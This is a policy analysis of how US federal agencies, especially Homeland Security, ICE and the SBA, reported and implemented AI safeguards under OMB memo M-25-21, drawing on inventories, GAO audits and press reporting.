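FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described several status changes in the Department of Homeland Security's July update. The department had previously listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress at sea as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2024. It had also listed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but the update gave a start date of June 2025.

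ICE also moved its "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool back to pilot status without explaining why, and deleted the entries about its safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". According to the department, the tool had been operational since September 2025. M-25-21 exempts pilots for "a proposed AI use case", and a tool that has been operational for months doesn't fit that description well. ICE may have scaled the tool back to a real trial, but the public entry doesn't show whether it did, or whether the CAIO certified the pilot.

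In the same update, CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the safeguard work and then deleted the evidence of it.

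The department did explain why it downgraded another use case, a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It called the database an advanced search function. There was also one upgrade, by the Transportation Security Administration, which reclassified its "Answer Engine" screening tool as high-impact and provided information about its safeguards.

### The OPM guidance on hiring

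Quinn Anex-Ries, Bowman's colleague, told FedScoop that OPM's August 2026 hiring guidance uses reasoning similar to that in agencies' inventories. Besides evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer, OPM considers two other uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate.

OPM accepts that M-25-21's high-impact presumption for federal employment covers résumé screening, recommendations about who is unqualified, and the scoring and ranking of candidates. But it argues that agencies can usually rebut the presumption if an official reviews the whole application as well as the AI's summary, and justifies the decision from the underlying record. Each score must also trace back to the agency's scoring criteria and the applicant's own responses. If officials just approve the output, or their recorded reasons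 merely restate the AI's, OPM says the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

These conditions are stricter than OPM's main conclusion suggests, but they also weaken the reason for using the tool. An official who reads every application in full won't save much time, and OPM wants agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, from the 87 reported in its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. In its guidance, OPM lets officials review "in summary form" how the AI arrived at a score, and tells agencies to use sampling to establish that screening is accurate enough to rely on. OPM therefore seems to expect officials to rely on the AI to some extent, which is the situation the presumption was meant to cover.

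OPM consulted OMB, but the guidance represents OPM's own views, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Agencies must still assess each use and document the determination to the CAIO. OPM supplies model wording for the determination and a sample waiver request. It also tells agencies to revisit a determination if testing or audits show that officials aren't reviewing applications as described. OPM plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring, which could provide the outside check that M-25-21 no longer requires for determinations.

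Homeland Security had been more cautious about a similar tool. In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. It labelled the use high-impact and had retired the tool by July. Under OPM's guidance, an agency could now determine that a comparable tool isn't high-impact, provided officials review the applications themselves and can trace how the model reached each score.

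## Did agencies put the safeguards in place, and how did watchdogs judge the change?

Most public evidence on whether agencies met the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards comes from their own inventories, which are not very reliable.

### The 2025 inventory

OMB's combined 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases, 445 of them high-impact. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, almost half. HHS reported the most uses overall (447), followed by NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). These totals include planned uses, pilots and some retired uses.

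GovExec reported growth of 105% since 2024, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) both put it at about 70%. The figures differ because they use different totals for 2024. GovExec started from 1,757, which fits the Federation of American Scientists' figure of "more than 1,700" for the end of 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Agencies most likely added entries after the first count, in which case 70% is the better figure.

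Even 70% probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was because the agency had started reporting research and development. Without NASA, growth would be roughly 50%.

Comparing agencies is harder still. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages, such as R, as AI uses, while others didn't. ICE marked uses as not high-impact when the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, but CBP kept the high-impact label for uses it described in similar terms. Two Justice Department offices even disagreed on whether what appears to be the same tool was high-impact. The tool, PATTERN, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

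Agencies labelled 12.3% of the uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact, compared with 16.5% labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. If all 32 had been labelled high-impact, the 2025 share would still be only about 13%, so the fall seems to come more from new entries without the label, including NASA's, than from relabelling.

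### What agencies reported after the deadline

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This figure is better read as a measure of how much work remained than as evidence of widespread non-compliance, because Brookings counted safeguards that agencies had marked "in process" as missing, and agencies' inventories were due in January, before the deadline for the safeguards themselves.

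In April, FedScoop compared what agencies told its reporters with their updated inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place; it had paused or stopped anything non-compliant | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers about safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
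| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in development; independent review incomplete |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information about appeals for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still checking the status of its uses | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
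| General Services Administration | It had not had to stop any use | No risk levels |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |

Veterans Affairs matters most here because it runs so many of these systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It filled in nine fields on safeguards for each deployed use. This is progress, but agencies can answer such fields with "in-progress", so a completed form doesn't prove that the safeguards are in place.

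NASA's assurance seems inconsistent with its own inventory. If the tool was in operation, NASA should have waived the missing practices or stopped using it. M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", which gives State a possible defence, but State didn't make that argument in its entries. Labor had the easiest task because it had only one high-impact use to bring into compliance.

Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update when FedScoop checked. HHS had only two high-impact uses to report on, although FedScoop reported in *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* that the department had also downgraded several systems.

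The gaps in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory are more worrying. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the inventory showed no finished impact assessment for any of the FBI's nine high-impact uses, and that other parts of Justice were in a similar position. FedScoop reported that all of the FBI's high-impact uses were already in operation for law enforcement. Justice said all the required work was under way and that it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it.

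Homeland Security posted an update in July. Justice and HHS do not appear to have posted one since, and it is unclear whether Commerce and Transportation have.

In its update, Homeland Security filled in most of the answers about safeguards for its 50-odd high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked in FedScoop what had happened with these tools between April and July. The department may have finished the work on time and published it late, or it may have kept running tools that OMB had told it to stop using. The inventory gives no completion dates that would show which happened.

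Some of the new answers are also debatable. The Transportation Security Administration began using its "Answer Engine" screening tool on 11 June and marked the appeals requirement as not applicable. Tom Bowman, also of CDT, objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or kept from travelling.

ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, guessed that the score hadn't worked as intended, so its retirement may have been unrelated to the deadline.

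### Mobile Fortify

ICE agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, scans their fingerprints without contact or photographs an identity document. The app sends the data to CBP, which runs it through government matching systems. The agent then sees possible matches and their biographical information.

ICE put the app into operation on 20 May 2025 and classified it as high-impact. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, as reproduced on the unofficial DHS AI Explorer site, contains ICE's January 2026 answers on each safeguard:

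- **Pre-deployment testing:** in progress
- **Impact assessment:** in progress
- **Independent review:** in progress
- **Ongoing monitoring:** protocols in development
- **Operator training:** the same answer as for monitoring, word for word
- **Fail-safe:** in progress
- **Appeals:** process in development
- **User feedback:** in progress

ICE had therefore been using the app on people for eight months without reporting any safeguard as complete. It had not yet identified the potential impacts, which it said it would do during the impact assessment. ICE had not missed OMB's April deadline, which was still more than two months away, but pre-deployment testing loses much of its purpose if it finishes after the app is already in use.

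MeriTalk reported that members of Congress had asked ICE how it tested the app before using it. ICE's inventory entry says the agency "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models because CBP owns and operates them. CBP has its own entry for the app, and it makes sense for CBP to test the models it runs, but those tests wouldn't necessarily show how well the app works on a hurried photo taken in the street. ICE is also responsible for training its agents and giving people a way to contest a match.

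In a November 2025 letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a coalition accused ICE of treating the app's result as a "definitive determination of immigration status". The coalition cited a Homeland Security policy that bars using facial recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action. If its account is right, agents were giving a list of possible matches much more weight than the policy allows.

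Some of ICE's answers later changed. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported that in an update dated 12 June, ICE said it had established sufficient monitoring protocols. ICE published no monitoring results or error rate, so outsiders can't check whether the protocols are sufficient.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The best evidence against this is a February finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported by EconoTimes, that the department's January inventory contained the required information. The two judgements are partly compatible, because an entry can have every field filled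 in and still give the public almost no information about whether the tool is accurate, as ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify did.

### What the auditors found

GAO's main report on OMB's AI guidance since M-25-21, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deals with privacy. GAO convened 12 experts for three days in January 2025, and they identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO set aside three that OMB couldn't reasonably be expected to address in guidance, then compared OMB's AI, data and privacy guidance with the other ten.

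It concluded that OMB had fully addressed two of the ten problems, the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of expanding AI use while protecting privacy. It found that OMB had partially addressed the other eight. For instance, M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI, but OMB doesn't explain how to avoid exposing sensitive data when they evaluate or audit a model. OMB also doesn't list the kinds of privacy risk agencies should consider when they update their policies.

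GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it fill the other gaps through new guidance or by helping agencies share information. OMB didn't comment on the draft report, and GAO's *Information Security* page still listed both recommendations as open in April 2026.

OMB could have pointed out that GAO found its guidance at least partly addressed every challenge, and that GAO rated guidance as partial if it missed any component of a challenge. Agencies must also follow older privacy laws, regardless of what M-25-21 leaves out.

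But GAO's method favors OMB in another way, because it assesses what the guidance tells agencies to do, not whether they do it. GAO gave OMB full marks on staff skills for urging agencies to recruit and train people. Two days earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that staff cuts left the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. The IRS also had an incomplete AI inventory and no plan for finding the skills it lacked. In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) covered another report, which found that the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

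The Small Business Administration (SBA) did worse: GAO found that it had published no AI inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk (2026). Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. In September, the agency's inspector general reported that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

The inspector general also found a pilot missing from the inventory. Bracken reported that the SBA had signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot and was using AI to look for fraud in pandemic-era loans. The inspector general believed this use was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

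As in the earlier fraud score example, the managers may be right if a flag only prompts an investigation. But exempting the use would still require a written determination or a certified pilot, and the SBA would have had to list it either way.

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Its managers said they had spent the past year on IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability, which would make more advanced tools possible later. That order of work would be reasonable for an agency with little AI, but not for the SBA, which is already using a model to look for fraud. Agencies do have a lot to comply with, since GAO has counted 94 federal AI requirements. But some take far more work than others, so the total is a poor measure of the burden on any one agency.

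### Uneven capacity and slow progress

In her March 2026 analysis for FAS, Langevin predicted this sort of unevenness. She accepts that agencies need different criteria for different uses, such as medical tools and benefits claims, but she objects that M-25-21 also lets each agency design its own procedures. People's protection, she argues, will therefore depend more on an agency's money and staff than on the risks of its AI. She notes that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025 and that the government cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps.

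Langevin compared the two memos and examined four agencies' plans at one point in time, so she could not yet test the prediction against results. Later evidence from the SBA and the IRS gives it some support. Homeland Security fits less well. Langevin cites it as an agency with well-developed governance, yet it reported on its safeguards months late, so capacity isn't the whole explanation. She allows for this when she writes that well-resourced agencies can comply "if they choose to".

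Staff cuts may also weaken safeguards that an agency has formally adopted. In October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported this view from an IT official at the Agriculture Department. It is one official's opinion, but M-25-21 relies heavily on human oversight, as does OPM's argument that AI for screening job applicants usually isn't high-impact. Both assume that agencies have enough staff to check the AI's work.

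CDT's main complaint is about slow progress. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, so it was "pretty concerning" if some still struggled to report progress. He saw the continuity between the two memos as a sign of bipartisan support for the safeguards.

The most obvious excuse is the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. OMB accepted it as a reason to publish the inventories eight weeks late but kept the April deadline for the safeguards. Homeland Security also had a partial shutdown in spring 2026, which had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop published its April report. Darrell West of Brookings was unsympathetic, saying people "knew this deadline was coming up".

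West is mostly right, since the first shutdown took up only about an eighth of the year that OMB allowed. Homeland Security has a better excuse than the other four late departments, because its second shutdown covered the deadline. CDT is also judging from public inventories, and an agency may have safeguards that it hasn't reported there.

### Compliance before 2025

Many agencies were falling short of federal AI requirements before M-25-21. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of 20 agencies' AI inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. Ten of the 23 large civilian agencies GAO examined had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal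 AI rules.

Homeland Security's problems also predate M-25-21. In February 2025, two months before the memo, Biometric Update reported that the department's inspector general had credited it with appointing a Chief AI Officer and issuing guidance but found its AI governance inadequate. According to EconoTimes, an earlier audit by the inspector general found that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public inventory without formal justification.

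Given this history, it is hard to blame M-25-21 for incomplete inventories. The history is less useful for judging the safeguards. GAO's 2023 findings predate M-24-10, so they aren't evidence of how well agencies would have followed the Biden-era rules had they stayed in force.

There is some evidence that some agencies have become less transparent. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on M-24-10, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs gave less detail in its 2025 release than in its 2024 inventory about how it managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. She acknowledged that the department might still be taking the same care without publishing the details, but said the omission gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.
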